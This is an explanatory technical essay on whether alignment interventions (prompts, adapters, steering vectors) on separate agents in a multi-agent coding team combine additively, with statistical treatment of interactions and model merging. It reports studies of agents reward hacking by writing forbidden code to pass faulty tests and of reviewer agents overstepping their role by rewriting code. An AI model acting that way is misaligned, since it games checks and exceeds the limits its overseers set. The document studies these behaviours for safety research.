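# Testing whether alignment interventions on individual agents compose in a population

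## Agents, interventions and shared tasks

An alignment intervention is a change a developer makes to an AI system so that it behaves more as people want, such as more honestly or with more care about security. Developers usually test such a change on a single system, but many systems now split a job among several agents, especially in programming. In *Agents with Feelings?*, Ding, Zimmermann and Ahmed (2026) built a team of three agents, each a language model (a program that continues a text) with its own role. A planner writes a plan for a programming problem, and a coder turns the plan into code. The system runs the code on some public test cases and passes the results to a reviewer, which accepts the code or sends it back with comments. After at most three rounds of revision, the system returns the latest version, even if the reviewer hasn't accepted it.

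Suppose a developer wants such a team to write fewer programs with security holes, and changes each agent by a different method. The planner gets a system prompt that tells it to list the security requirements of every task. The coder gets an adapter, a small set of extra weights trained on secure code. The reviewer gets a steering vector, a direction added to the model's internal activations while it runs, to make it less likely to approve flawed work. Each change, made alone, lowers the number of holes. The open question is what the three changes do together.

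The three changes together may not produce the sum of their separate gains. If the coder with its adapter rarely leaves a hole in the code, the stricter reviewer has little left to catch, and most of the reviewer's gain disappears. If the planner's list gives the reviewer something definite to check against, those two changes may achieve more than the sum of their gains. If the reviewer is so strict that it never accepts anything, it uses up all three rounds and the team hands over the last version anyway, even though the coder may have broken something in it while responding to the third set of comments. The developer can't tell from the separate tests which of these will happen.

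### Agents, runs and channels

An agent is a language model with a role, instructions and a way to act or send messages. Two agents may run on the same underlying model, but they are separate agents because each has its own context, the text that the model takes in before it produces the next word. Agents that share one task and can affect one another form a population, or group. A run is one complete execution of the shared task by one group, starting with the original files and no memory of earlier attempts. Even if a coder and a reviewer exchange forty messages in a run, the run counts as one observation of the group, because each message depends on those before it.

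*Towards Ethical Multi-Agent Systems of Large Language Models* (Lee, Lauscher and Albrecht, 2025) proposes measuring such groups at three levels: the single agent, the messages between agents, and the system as a whole. Whether the team's programs have fewer holes is a question about the whole system, and measurements at the other two levels help to explain the answer.

An intervention on one agent can affect another only through a channel between them, so a tester needs to list the channels. The most obvious channel is messages. In *AgentForge* (2026), a system for automated software engineering, the planner sends a list of structured steps, each assigned to a specific agent, and all later work starts from that list. *Understanding and Bridging the Planner-Coder Gap* (2025) finds critical robustness problems in this handover from planner to coder. Shared files are another channel. When the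 AgentForge coder edits an existing file, it keeps the unchanged lines, so a flaw from an earlier step remains until an agent removes it. *Code as Agent Harness* (2026) describes shared code and feedback signals as the general medium through which coding agents interact.

Decisions about whether to accept work are another channel of influence because they determine whether there is another round. When Ding and colleagues gave all three agents highly conscientious personas, 74.8% of coding tasks went into revision, compared with 58.3% with the opposite personas. Some groups also vote, and the voting rule itself makes each agent's effect depend on the others' votes. With three voters and majority rule, changing one vote changes the outcome only when the other two disagree.

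Agents may affect each other's work through channels that their instructions don't allow. Yang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Mind Your Own Role*, studied agents that do another role's work, such as a reviewer that rewrites the code when its instructions allow only comments. In ChatDev, a simulated software company, agents running on a 7-billion-parameter model did this at least once in 42.67% of tasks. A tester who assumed that the reviewer acts only through its comments would have been wrong about a good part of those runs.

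### Steering vectors

A language model breaks text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and passes them through a stack of layers. Each layer computes a long list of numbers, called activations, for every token. Many behaviours correspond roughly to a direction in the space of activations, and steering changes a behaviour by shifting the activations along its direction.

Panickssery, Gabrieli and colleagues (2023), in *Steering Llama 2 via Contrastive Activation Addition*, set out the standard recipe. They take many multiple-choice questions and write each one down twice, once ending in the answer letter that shows the behaviour and once ending in the letter that shows its opposite. They run the model on both versions, record the activations at one layer at the position of the answer letter, subtract, and average over all the pairs:

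v = average of (activation with the behaviour − activation without it)

With activations of just two numbers instead of thousands, the arithmetic fits on a line. Say two examples with the behaviour give (3, 1) and (5, 2), with mean (4, 1.5), and their counterparts give (1, 1) and (2, 0), with mean (1.5, 0.5). The steering vector is the difference, (2.5, 1). While the model writes its answer, the developer replaces each activation h at that layer with

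h′ = h + αv

where the coefficient α sets the strength. At α = 2 the developer adds (5, 2) at every token after the prompt. A negative α pushes the other way.

Steering requires no training, but it does require access to the activations, which in practice means running the model's weights on one's own machine. Panickssery and colleagues made a vector in less than five minutes on a single graphics processor. Choosing the layer and the steering strength, α, takes some trial and error. They tried every layer and found that layer 13 and its neighbours worked best in the smaller of their two models, and they had to limit α because large values degraded the text. Sun and Zhang (2026) found the same limit in *Persona Vectors in Games*. As their coefficient approached 5 in either direction, the stated reasoning stopped matching the final choice and the model sometimes switched between English and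 Chinese. Strength can also vary during a run. Yang and colleagues multiply α by a detector's running estimate of whether the agent is leaving its role. Constant steering in ChatDev produced fewer oversteps (93 against 132) but lower software quality, apparently because it also disturbed agents that were behaving properly.

Steering one agent can go wrong in several ways, even at a sensible strength. The vector may do nothing or backfire on some inputs even when it helps on average. Braun (2026), in *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, traces this to behaviours that a single straight direction represents badly. *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed* (2026) sorts failed prompts into types, and in the most common type the prompt's activation points away from the steering direction. Steering also commonly changes behaviours it did not target. Ong, Sim and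 colleagues (2026), in *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering*, scored 67 behaviours and found that steering one of them shifted roughly 22 to 33 others. Steering can also affect a model's words and choices differently, as in a game of trust where Sun and Zhang's forgiveness vector made answers sound more forgiving but made the model's choices less forgiving.

*Activation Steering Transfer to Agents* (Pinto, 2026) compares the steering strength needed to reach half the full effect in ordinary chat with the strength needed when the same model runs as a tool-using agent. From chat to agent, that strength rose from 4.8 to 5.9 for one Llama model and fell from 33.0 to 20.6 for one Qwen model. This may be the most awkward finding for group tests, because a coefficient tuned in chat can be too weak or too strong once the model joins a team, even before any other agent is changed.

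### Adapters

Most of a language model's weights sit in large tables of numbers, or matrices. Ordinary fine-tuning adjusts all of them. The method of Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021), in *LoRA*, leaves the original matrix W untouched and trains two thin matrices, B and A, whose product has the same shape as W. The model then computes with

W + BA

A 4,096 by 4,096 matrix W holds about 16.8 million numbers. With a rank of 8, B has 8 columns and A has 8 rows, and together they hold 65,536 numbers. B starts at zero, so training begins from the original model.

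Making an adapter requires the model's weights (or a provider's fine-tuning service), training examples and more computing power than steering. For each role in ChatDev, Yang and colleagues used almost nine times as much computation on an adapter as on a steering vector and its detector. But adapters are easy to swap, so they are a natural way to build different agents on one base model. *LRAgent* (Jeon, Ha and Kim, 2026) runs a planning agent, an acting agent and a reflecting agent on one shared model with three adapters.

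The strength of an adapter depends on the training data, the length of training and a constant that multiplies BA, usually written α/r, where r is the rank. This α is unrelated to the steering coefficient. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) describes this constant as the user's control over the size of the learned update, though Hu and colleagues fixed it early and did not tune it. Most experiments treat an adapter as either present or absent.

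An adapter may not help. *Adaptive Minds* (2025) reports large gains from well-trained adapters, no change from weakly specialised ones and, in some cases, accuracy below that of the base model. Like other fine-tuning, training an adapter can also damage behaviour it was not meant to change. Lee and colleagues cite work in which innocuous fine-tuning weakened a model's alignment. It also matters whether the adapters were trained together. In *Training Small LLMs as Spatial Multi-Agent Policies* (2026), each agent has a private adapter, but all the adapters learn together from one team score. Each adapter has therefore adjusted to partners that also have adapters, so removing one from that team measures something different from adding one to a team that has none.

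### System prompts

A system prompt is text at the start of an agent's context, before the task and any messages from other agents. It changes the text that the model continues, but not the model's weights or how it computes. Anyone who can send text to the model can use one, including customers who have no access to its weights.

Developers set the strength of a prompt through wording, length and examples, since it has no coefficient to adjust. Ding and colleagues wrote persona descriptions of 120 to 180 words, with traits such as conscientiousness set to "high" or "low". Yang and colleagues added examples of good and bad conduct to the role prompts in ChatDev, which cut the share of tasks with overstepping from 42.67% to 25.92%. In about a quarter of tasks, an agent still did what its prompt ruled out, which is the typical failure of prompting.

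Prompts are still often more effective than steering. In *RealControlBench*, Cai, Hu and colleagues (2026) tested both on simple formatting demands. Prompts succeeded 90% to 96% of the time, compared with 28% to 39% for the best steering method on each model. Prompts have side effects too. Asking one model for shorter reasoning cut the length of its reasoning by 41.5% and lowered its accuracy from 80.6% to 77.0%. Lee and colleagues cite evidence that prompts against bias stop working when the context fills up with other material. In a group, much of that material comes from other agents, so the effect of prompting one agent could depend on what the others write.

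### Four numbers

Panickssery and colleagues also combined a system prompt with a steering vector in one model, Llama 2 13B Chat. One behaviour they tested was corrigibility, the model's willingness to let people correct or modify it. They measured this as the average probability the model assigned to the corrigible answer over 50 questions.

| | Steering off | Steering on |
|---|---|---|
| **Prompt off** | 0.57 | 0.83 |
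| **Prompt on** | 0.79 | 0.93 |

The prompt and the steering vector are the factors, the things that the experimenter varies. Each has two levels, off and on. Each combination of levels is a cell, so there are four. (The software team has three factors and needs eight.)

Steering raises the score by 0.26 without the prompt and by 0.14 with it, so its main effect is the average, 0.20. The prompt raises the score by 0.22 without steering and by 0.10 with it, so its main effect is 0.16. These averages leave out the interaction. Its simplest measure is the difference in differences, which is the effect of steering with the prompt minus its effect without the prompt, or 0.14 − 0.26 = −0.12. Using the prompt's effects gives the same result, 0.10 − 0.22 = −0.12. Together, steering and the prompt raise the score by 0.12 less than the sum of their effects when each is used alone.

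Some of that shortfall was unavoidable. Adding both separate effects to the starting score gives 0.57 + 0.26 + 0.22 = 1.05, and no probability can exceed 1, so whether two interventions add up depends partly on the scale used to measure them. An interaction can also reverse an effect. In the same experiment, steering raised the refusal score from 0.78 to 0.86 without the prompt but lowered it from 0.95 to 0.92 with the prompt. The main effect averages these two changes into a gain of 0.025, so the reversal isn't visible in it. Ding and colleagues left interactions between personality traits out of their model to keep it simple. They estimated only a main effect for each trait, so their estimates don't show whether one trait changes the effect of another.

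### One model or several agents

In that experiment, both changes acted on the same model. Whether interventions on different agents work together in one task is a separate question.

Two interventions on the same model act on the same computation. Steering vectors add to the same activations and adapters add to the same weights, so they can cancel or distort each other before the model produces any output. In the software team, the coder's adapter never touches the reviewer's activations, even if both agents run on the same base model. The reviewer receives the coder's code, and the effect of the reviewer's steering vector depends on that code. Comparing the directions of two vectors can't show whether they will work together in separate agents, because the vectors are never added together. Two changes that would ruin each other in one model may work well in two agents, and the reverse can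 also happen.

In *Identifying Cooperative Personalities in Multi-agent Contexts through Personality Steering with Representation Engineering*, Ong, Lye and colleagues (2025) first steered the personality of one player in a repeated prisoner's dilemma against scripted opponents, then had two steered players play each other. Each player's move affected the other's prison sentence, and both players had a record of earlier rounds. Good single-agent results also don't show what will happen when every agent receives the same treatment. In *Multi-LLM Systems Exhibit Robust Semantic Collapse* (2026), steering cut a sycophancy score by 58% in a single model, but groups of such agents still became more alike.

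The line between the two questions can blur when agents share stored computation. To save memory, Jeon and colleagues let agents reuse one another's intermediate results for text that several of them process. Numbers from one agent's computation then enter another's directly, without passing through a message or file. They found the shared part of these results nearly identical across agents, so the effect may be small. A tester studying effects between agents should still turn this sharing off or count it as another channel.

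## What it means for interventions to compose

A developer who says that three interventions "work together" could mean that their effects add up, that none of them undoes another, or only that the team passed its test with all three in place. The same runs can support one of these claims and refute another, so the developer has to choose which claim to test before looking at the results.

### Outcomes that depend on every agent's treatment

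Write z₁ = 1 when the first agent has its intervention and z₁ = 0 when it doesn't, and do the same for the other agents. The average outcome of a group of N agents over many fresh runs is then

Y(z₁, z₂, ..., z_N)

Each agent has two settings, so a group of N agents has 2^N of these averages, or 1,024 for a group of ten. For a pair, Y₁₀ is short for Y(1, 0), the outcome when only the first agent has its intervention.

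In an ordinary drug trial, as in most experiments, researchers assume that a patient's recovery depends only on that patient's own pill, so each patient has just two possible outcomes, one with the drug and one without it. *Spillover Effects in Experimental Data* (Aronow, Eckles and colleagues, 2020) describes this as an assumption of no interference, which is part of the "stable unit treatment value assumption" (SUTVA). The assumption fails when fertiliser washes from one plot into the next. It also fails for vaccines, because a person's risk of infection depends partly on whether their contacts have been vaccinated.

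The assumption fails for a team of agents because the agents exist to use one another's work. It still fails if we allow for interference only between agents that talk directly. As Xu and Forastiere (2026) note from earlier work in *Higher-order Spillover Effects Under Partial Interference*, effects that travel through a network can reach any unit at the end of a path. The planner in the software team may never message the reviewer, but a change to the planner can still affect the reviewer through the code.

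Aronow and colleagues give the example of an experiment in Kenya in which half the households in some villages received about $400 each. Three years later, recipients consumed $235 a month on average, their neighbours who got nothing consumed $188, and households in villages outside the programme consumed $217. Recipients therefore consumed $47 a month more than their neighbours, but only $18 more than households in the outside villages. Neither difference can be treated as the single effect of the transfer, because the neighbours appear to have lost out, and neither predicts what would happen if every household got the money. Similarly, results from a team in which half the agents are treated don't predict how the team would behave if all of them were.

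Even when agents within a run affect each other, separate runs can still be somewhat independent. *Designs for Vaccine Studies* describes the assumption of partial interference, under which people affect others in their own group but not in other groups. Vaccine researchers have to hope that this is roughly true of villages, but someone testing agents can largely ensure it by starting every run fresh.

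### Direct effects, spillovers and interactions

Take the coder and the reviewer, and let the outcome be the share of flawed drafts that the reviewer approves. These numbers are invented:

| | Reviewer not steered | Reviewer steered |
|---|---|---|
| **Coder without adapter** | 50% | 25% |
| **Coder with adapter** | 60% | 45% |

The direct effect of steering is how much it changes the reviewer's behaviour while the coder's treatment stays fixed. It is −25 points without the adapter and −15 with it. The spillover effect is how much the reviewer's behaviour changes when the coder's treatment changes and the reviewer's own stays fixed. It is +10 points for an unsteered reviewer, perhaps because the adapter removes the obvious flaws and leaves the ones that are hard to spot. *Policy-relevant causal effect estimation using instrumental variables with interference* (2025) defines both effects this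 way. Without interference, the direct effect would be the same in both rows and the spillover effect would be zero.

The interaction is the difference between the two direct effects. If the first subscript stands for the coder and the second for the reviewer, it is

(Y₁₁ − Y₁₀) − (Y₀₁ − Y₀₀) = Y₁₁ − Y₁₀ − Y₀₁ + Y₀₀

or 45 − 60 − 25 + 50 = +10 points. VanderWeele and Knol (2014), in *A Tutorial on Interaction*, give "super-additive" as the name for a positive value and "sub-additive" for a negative one. The words can mislead here. When Y is a rate of bad outcomes, a positive interaction means that the two interventions together prevent less than the additive forecast.

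Spillover can occur without interaction. If the bottom right cell were 35%, the adapter would raise the approval rate by 10 points whether or not the developer steered the reviewer, and the interaction would be zero.

An interaction also doesn't imply spillover when the outcome belongs to the whole group. Suppose two coders each write half of a program and never see each other's work. Each coder's half has a security hole 50% of the time, and an intervention on either coder cuts that coder's rate to 10%. The share of programs with at least one hole is 75% with no intervention, 55% with either one and 19% with both. Each intervention alone lowers the share by 20 points, but the two together lower it by 56, because fixing one half makes the program secure only if the other half has no hole. The interaction is −16 points, even though neither coder influenced the other.

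### Three agents

With a third agent, the interaction between the first two can itself change when the third intervention is on. The size of that change is the three-way interaction:

Y₁₁₁ − Y₁₁₀ − Y₁₀₁ − Y₀₁₁ + Y₁₀₀ + Y₀₁₀ + Y₀₀₁ − Y₀₀₀

It differs from the total departure from the additive forecast. Katsoulis and Bamia (2020), in *Moving from two- to multi-way interactions among binary risk factors*, show that the total is the three-way interaction plus the three pairwise interactions, each measured with the third factor off. These parts can cancel, as they do in this invented result for the software team:

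| Agents with their intervention | Programs with a hole | Additive forecast |
|---|---|---|
| None | 40% | |
| Planner | 34% | |
| Coder | 20% | |
| Reviewer | 28% | |
| Planner and coder | 16% | 14% |
| Planner and reviewer | 16% | 22% |
| Coder and reviewer | 16% | 8% |
| All three | 2% | 2% |

The pairwise interactions are +2, −6 and +8 points, which sum to +4, and the three-way interaction of −4 cancels them. A developer who checked only the last row would therefore conclude that the effects add. If somebody later deleted the planner's prompt, an additive forecast for the remaining two interventions would be too optimistic by 8 points.

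Katsoulis and Bamia examined the combined effect of smoking, obesity and a poor diet on mortality in data on 15,903 Greek women. Together, the three raised mortality by more than the sum of their separate effects. The excess was 1.20 times the baseline risk, though it wasn't statistically significant. The three-way interaction contributed 1.98 times the baseline risk, but the pairwise interactions were all negative and partly cancelled it.

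The term "three-way interaction" doesn't always mean the same quantity. *Compound Prompt Constraints in LLM Code Generation* (2026), a study of prompts that combine a format, a persona and a sense of urgency, uses it for the total departure. *More Is Not Always Better* (2026) reports the narrower quantity for three components of a single agent. That quantity was +0.175 on one question-answering benchmark (95% CI: 0.004 to 0.352) and about zero on a mathematics benchmark.

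Measuring either quantity requires results from separate combinations, and the narrower one requires all eight. *EO-Agents* (2026) ran all eight for a pipeline with a filter, a generator and a judge. It varied which of two commercial models filled each role, so its results aren't evidence about alignment interventions, but its design is the right one for studying them.

### Four claims and the decisions they serve

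"These interventions compose" can stand for any of four claims. For two agents they look like this, where m is the equivalence margin, the largest interaction the tester will treat as negligible:

| Claim | What has to be true | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| Exact additivity | The interaction is zero | Whether to accept a theory of how the interventions act |
| Additivity within a margin | The interaction lies between −m and m | Whether to approve interventions one at a time and let teams mix them |
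| No reversal of sign | Each intervention helps whether the other is on or off | Whether to switch one on without knowing what else is on |
| Acceptable full treatment | Y₁₁ meets a limit set in advance | Whether to release this particular group |

Data can refute exact additivity but can't establish it, because any finite number of runs is too noisy to reveal a small enough interaction. Few developers need exact additivity. The second claim, that interactions are no larger than m, is more useful to a company that wants a catalogue of approved adapters and prompts. Testers can support it with an equivalence test, which checks whether the data rule out larger interactions.

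The third claim does not predict effect sizes. Testing it in a team of three takes twelve comparisons, because each of the three interventions could do harm under any of the four settings of the other two. The fourth claim, which matters most on the day of release, requires only one cell and a limit.

The four claims are only loosely ordered from strong to weak. Exact additivity implies additivity within any margin, which rules out a reversal if the margin is smaller than both separate effects. With a margin of 5 points, an intervention that helps by 3 points alone could do harm when combined with the other and still satisfy additivity within that margin. The first three claims don't imply the fourth. If the limit is 5% violations, a team that goes from 40% to 39% with either intervention alone and to 38% with both satisfies the first three but fails the fourth. Another team might go from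 40% to 3% with the first intervention, 10% with the second and 4% with both. This team meets the limit, although the developer would do better to leave out the second intervention.

A formal result supports requiring the fourth test even when every part has passed its own. *Safety is Non-Compositional* (2026) proves that two agents that cannot reach a forbidden goal alone may be able to reach it by combining their capabilities. The proof needs only a goal that requires two capabilities together, with each agent holding one. The result concerns what agents can do, not how an intervention changes their behaviour. But testing the parts separately can miss a failure of the whole for interventions too.

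Some research on single models uses a different definition. Kolbeinsson, O'Brien and colleagues (2024) say in *Composable Interventions for Language Models* that interventions compose if none reduces another's success and the order of applying them doesn't matter. They judge each intervention by its own criterion, such as whether an edited fact remains after the model is compressed. Agents in a team, by contrast, share an outcome, and order hardly matters when the changes are made to separate agents before the run begins. For example, a developer can install the coder's adapter before or after the reviewer's steering vector and get the same team.

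### A bad group is a different finding

In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) gave agents programming problems in which one test was faulty, so that only forbidden code could pass every test. Agents cheated in 7% of cases when working alone and in 33% during the first round when working in teams. Vaid traced the increase largely to one sentence in the team's instructions about how the system accepts work. None of these agents had an alignment intervention, so the comparison cannot show whether two interventions interact.

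Suppose an agent alone breaks a rule in 10% of runs, and an intervention cuts that to 5%. In a pair, the rate is 40% with neither agent treated, 30% with either one treated, and 20% with both treated. The interaction is 20 − 30 − 30 + 40 = 0, so each intervention lowers the pair's rate by 10 points whether or not the other agent is treated. A developer who had tested only single agents and the fully treated pair would see 5% become 20% and might well blame a clash between the interventions, when the rate was higher because the pair broke the rule more often even without treatment.

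In this example, one intervention also saves 5 points alone and 10 in the pair. This is a third kind of finding, in which the effect of one intervention depends on the setting. To avoid counting that dependence as an interaction between interventions, the tester has to measure each "separate" effect inside the group, with the other agents present and untreated.

### One result, three verdicts

Suppose 40% of a team's runs break a rule, and each of two interventions alone cuts that to 20%. If their effects add on the probability scale, each removes 20 percentage points, so the forecast for both together is 0%. If each halves the risk instead, the forecast is 40% × ½ × ½ = 10%.

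A third answer uses odds, the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it doesn't. The odds are 0.4/0.6 = 0.667 at the start and 0.2/0.8 = 0.25 with either intervention alone, so each intervention multiplies the odds by 0.375. Both together give odds of 0.667 × 0.375² = 0.094, which is a probability of about 8.6%. Statisticians usually work with the logarithm of the odds, so that they can add the effects instead of multiplying them.

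Suppose the observed rate with both interventions is 9%. Their combined effect is then 9 percentage points smaller than predicted on the probability scale, slightly larger than predicted on the risk-ratio scale, and slightly smaller than predicted on the log-odds scale. All three comparisons are correct, because the predicted rate differs by scale.

Real data show the same pattern. VanderWeele and Knol use lung cancer rates of 0.11% for people with neither risk factor, 0.67% for non-smokers exposed to asbestos, 0.95% for smokers without asbestos exposure and 4.50% for smokers with it. Adding the two effects gives a prediction of 1.51% for the last group, which is far too low, and multiplying them gives about 5.8%, which is too high. They also point out that if both factors affect the outcome, they must interact on at least one of the additive and multiplicative scales. Reporting an interaction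 without naming the scale therefore tells the reader little more than that both treatments have an effect.

Researchers also face this choice of scale before they have any data. Walter and Belo (2023) show in *Design and analysis of factorial clinical trials* that the scale on which researchers assume no interaction affects the event rate they should expect among patients on both treatments and the number of patients they need.

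### What a second warning adds

One of Vaid's experiments uses agents to show the problem. Each tested agent could see a record of work by six teammates, one of whom had cheated. The record had no label showing whether the system had accepted the cheat. Some agents also saw one or two warnings in the team chat.

| Warnings | Agents that cheated | Share | Change in points | Share multiplied by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
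| None | 61 of 80 | 76% | | |
| One | 12 of 80 | 15% | −61 | 0.20 |
| Two | 2 of 80 | 2.5% | −12.5 | 0.17 |

In percentage points, the second warning reduced cheating about a fifth as much as the first, but it could hardly have done more because only 15 points remained. The proportional reductions were almost the same, since the first warning removed four-fifths of the cheating and the second removed five-sixths of what was left. On the log-odds scale, the second warning was again weaker, cutting the odds of cheating by a factor of 7, compared with 18 for the first.

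Doubling the first warning's effect on the probability scale gives a predicted cheating rate of −46%, which is impossible. Multiplying risks gives 3.0%, or 2.4 agents in 80, and the log-odds scale gives 1.0%, or 0.8 agents. Two agents cheated, which fits the multiplied risks a little better, but a true rate anywhere from about 0.3% to 9% could plausibly produce that count, so the data don't distinguish between those two scales.

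The warnings came from honest teammates in the chat, and the model used in the experiment wrote them from a fixed prompt. Vaid doesn't state in the main text whether two different teammates posted the two warnings. The agents whose cheating Vaid counted had no intervention of their own. The experiment therefore tests the effect of receiving one or two messages, and it is weaker evidence about treating two working agents, each of which might also change what it does with the task. It also lacks the fourth cell of a two-by-two design, in which agents receive only the other warning. Calling the result an interaction therefore assumes that either warning would have had the same effect alone, which is reasonable for two messages written from one prompt but wouldn't be for an adapter and a steering vector.

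### Choosing a scale

Pharmacologists often forecast the combined effect of two drugs with Bliss independence, a rule that multiplies the fractions each drug leaves unaffected. *Systems biology approaches for advancing the discovery of effective drug combinations* gives the example of two drugs that each hold a tumour to 40% of its normal growth. The rule forecasts that together they will hold it to 0.4 × 0.4 = 16%. In Bliss's original example, as *An Introduction to Terminology and Methodology of Chemical Synergy* recounts it, an organism dies from two compounds that may attack different vital systems. If the violation rate starts at 40% and two interventions each halve it, the rule forecasts a rate of 10%, which is the same as the multiplied-risk forecast.

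Suppose that 40 out of 100 runs would go wrong without any intervention, and that each intervention alone prevents 20 of those failures. If the two never prevent the same failure, none are left, which is the additive forecast. If they always prevent the same failures, 20 are left and the second intervention adds nothing. Bliss independence assumes that they overlap as much as expected by chance, which leaves 10.

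Bliss allowed for overlap in a more general formula, which *Drug Combinations* sets out. If the stronger drug affects a fraction E₁, the weaker one a fraction E₂, and r is the correlation between susceptibility to the two, the combined effect is

E₁ + E₂(1 − E₁)(1 − r)

With E₁ = E₂ = 0.5, this gives 0.75 at r = 0 and 0.5 at r = 1, matching the 10 and 20 bad runs above.

When a reviewer checks a coder's work, a hole gets through only if the coder leaves it and the reviewer then misses it, so the two probabilities multiply. *Annual Research Review*, on disorders of child development, likewise argues for the multiplicative scale when causes act at successive stages. But if the coder's adapter removes mainly the holes that a strict reviewer would have caught anyway, r is well above zero and the Bliss forecast is too optimistic. *Combination Cancer Therapy and Reference Models for Assessing Drug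 Synergy in Glioblastoma* lists a related limit, that researchers often apply the Bliss rule to drugs whose mechanisms are complex or unknown. The mechanisms of most steering vectors are surely complex or unknown too.

The argument for using percentage points is that they translate directly into numbers of events. VanderWeele and Knol imagine a drug that raises the cure rate from 2% to 5% in one group of patients and from 4% to 9% in another. The risk ratio is larger in the first group, 2.5 against 2.25. But 100 doses cure three extra people in the first group and five in the second, so a doctor with 100 doses should treat the second group despite its lower ratio. The same reasoning applies to a developer deciding which team should get an expensive intervention.

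Log-odds have more technical advantages. Their forecasts always stay between 0% and 100%, and standard regression software uses them. They also give the same forecast whether the tester counts violations or clean runs, which risk ratios don't. In the running example, either intervention alone raises clean runs from 60% to 80%, so multiplying the risk ratios forecasts 107% clean runs with both. When violations are rare, their odds and risks are nearly equal, so the two scales give nearly the same forecast if the tester counts violations.

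Some researchers argue that effects measured on ratio scales also vary less across settings. VanderWeele and Knol cite a review of 125 meta-analyses in which 59 showed clear variation in risk differences and 44 in odds ratios. They suspect that part of the gap reflects statistical power rather than how treatments work.

It is sensible to choose the scale based on the decision the test will inform. Percentage points suit a decision that depends on how many incidents a change will prevent, while multiplying risks gives a better forecast when agents act as successive filters. VanderWeele and Knol recommend reporting both, along with the raw rates, from which readers can calculate other measures. The tester should still name one scale for the verdict before the runs, because afterward it is too easy to pick one on which the interventions happen to compose.

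### Crossovers

Some interactions, but not all, disappear when the outcome is measured on a different scale. Berrington de González and Cox (2007), in *Interpretation of interaction*, call an interaction removable if some transformation of the outcome makes the effects additive. Taking logarithms of the risk makes the effects nearly additive in Vaid's warning data.

No change of scale can remove a crossover, where an intervention helps in one setting and does harm in another, because rescaling changes the distances between outcomes but keeps their order. If the reviewer's steering lowers violations when the coder is untreated and raises them when the coder has its adapter, it will do so on every scale, while additivity would require the two changes to be equal. Berrington de González and Cox give an example from a large British study of women, in which one type of hormone therapy was associated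 with a 54% higher risk of endometrial cancer in women of normal weight and a 33% lower risk in obese women. Panickssery and colleagues' refusal scores also show a crossover, since steering raised them without the prompt and lowered them with it.

The third and fourth claims therefore don't depend on the scale, but the first two have no meaning until the tester names one. With two agents, if each intervention helps whether the other is on or off, there is always some scale on which the effects add exactly, though that scale may be useless. Berrington de González and Cox warn against achieving additivity with a measure nobody can interpret, such as the cube root of an outcome that isn't a volume.

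They also warn against the opposite mistake of counting only crossovers as real interactions, since crossovers are relatively rare and other interactions can matter a great deal. If two interventions cut violations from 40% to 20% separately and to 19% together, neither reverses the other's effect, but adding the second lowers violations by only one more percentage point.

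## Interference between interventions placed in one model

Two interventions in one model are much easier to study than two agents in one team. One pass over a prompt gives the model's exact probability for every possible next token, so a researcher can detect even small interactions without running a whole task hundreds of times for each combination of interventions. The most detailed measurements of interventions whose effects don't simply add therefore come from single models, where developers combine skills by adding weight changes ("merging") or steer several traits at once.

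### Adding task vectors

When a developer fine-tunes a model, the new weights minus the old ones form a task vector, τ. Task arithmetic builds one model out of several fine-tunes by adding their task vectors to the base weights θ₀:

θ = θ₀ + λ₁τ₁ + λ₂τ₂ + ...

Each λ scales its vector, so λ = 1 adds the whole vector. LoRA adapters fit the same formula because the product of an adapter's two thin matrices is an ordinary change in the weights. Merging requires no further training and no data.

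McClendon (2026), in *When Model Merging Rivals Joint Multi-Task Reinforcement Learning*, traces the method to Ilharco and colleagues, who observed in 2023 that task vectors interfere less when their cosine similarity is low. Cosine similarity is 1 for vectors that point the same way, 0 for vectors at right angles (orthogonal) and −1 for opposites. In early results, merges of two image classifiers kept nearly all of the specialists' accuracy, and merges of eight lost somewhat more.

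Developers often merge models because they can't pool the training data, so they can rarely compare the merge with a jointly trained model. McClendon made this comparison using two specialists, one trained on easier tasks and one on harder tasks in a set of simulated phone and computer apps. The specialists had a cosine similarity of 0.06 to 0.10. The base model completed 6.6% of 168 test tasks. The specialists, their merges and a jointly trained model each completed between 12% and 16%, with no significant difference between any two of them. With so few tasks, though, the test could easily have missed a loss of several percentage points. The merges scored below the other trained models on a measure that gives partial credit, but McClendon warns against reading much into that score.

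A developer makes a merged model by adding together the weight changes from each intervention, but their effects on behaviour may not add, because each layer applies nonlinear functions to the output of earlier layers. A change in an early layer alters the numbers that a change in a later layer acts on.

### Sign conflicts and redundant updates

Some interference is visible in the weights themselves. Take a model with three parameters and two invented task vectors:

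| | Parameter 1 | Parameter 2 | Parameter 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Maths vector** | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.1 |
| **Safety vector** | 0.1 | −0.3 | −0.8 |
| **Plain average** | 0.35 | 0.1 | −0.35 |
| **TIES-Merging** | 0.6 | 0.5 | −0.8 |

The two vectors change parameter 2 in opposite directions, which is a sign conflict, so averaging them nearly cancels both changes. On parameters 1 and 3, one vector makes a large change and the other a tiny one. The tiny change is probably redundant, meaning that removing it would barely affect performance on that vector's task, but averaging it in nearly halves the large change.

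TIES-Merging, a method from Yadav and colleagues, deals with both problems in three steps. It first trims each vector to its largest entries. Keeping two of the three entries here changes the maths vector to (0.6, 0.5, 0) and the safety vector to (0, −0.3, −0.8). It then adds the remaining values for each parameter and takes the sign of the sum. For parameter 2 the sum is 0.5 − 0.3 = 0.2, so the sign is positive. Finally, it averages only the entries with that sign, which gives the last row of the table.

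The merged model keeps the large changes but loses the safety vector's −0.3 entirely. When two vectors have entries with opposite signs, the merge keeps the larger one. In McClendon's merge, the signs of the two specialists agreed about as often as expected by chance, so the merge kept only the larger entry for roughly half of the parameters where both had a surviving entry. If one vector is larger at nearly every parameter, the merge will resolve nearly all conflicts in favor of that vector's task.

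### A forecast for every next token

In *When Do Task Vectors Interfere?*, Zhu, Li and Cai (2026) directly measured how much a merged model's behaviour departs from the sum of its parts, which conflicts between weights don't show. They trained adapters for mathematics, code, general instructions and safe responses on the same base models, with 3,000 examples per task and three random seeds. Then they merged the adapters in pairs at seven strengths each, from 0 to 1.2 in steps of 0.2.

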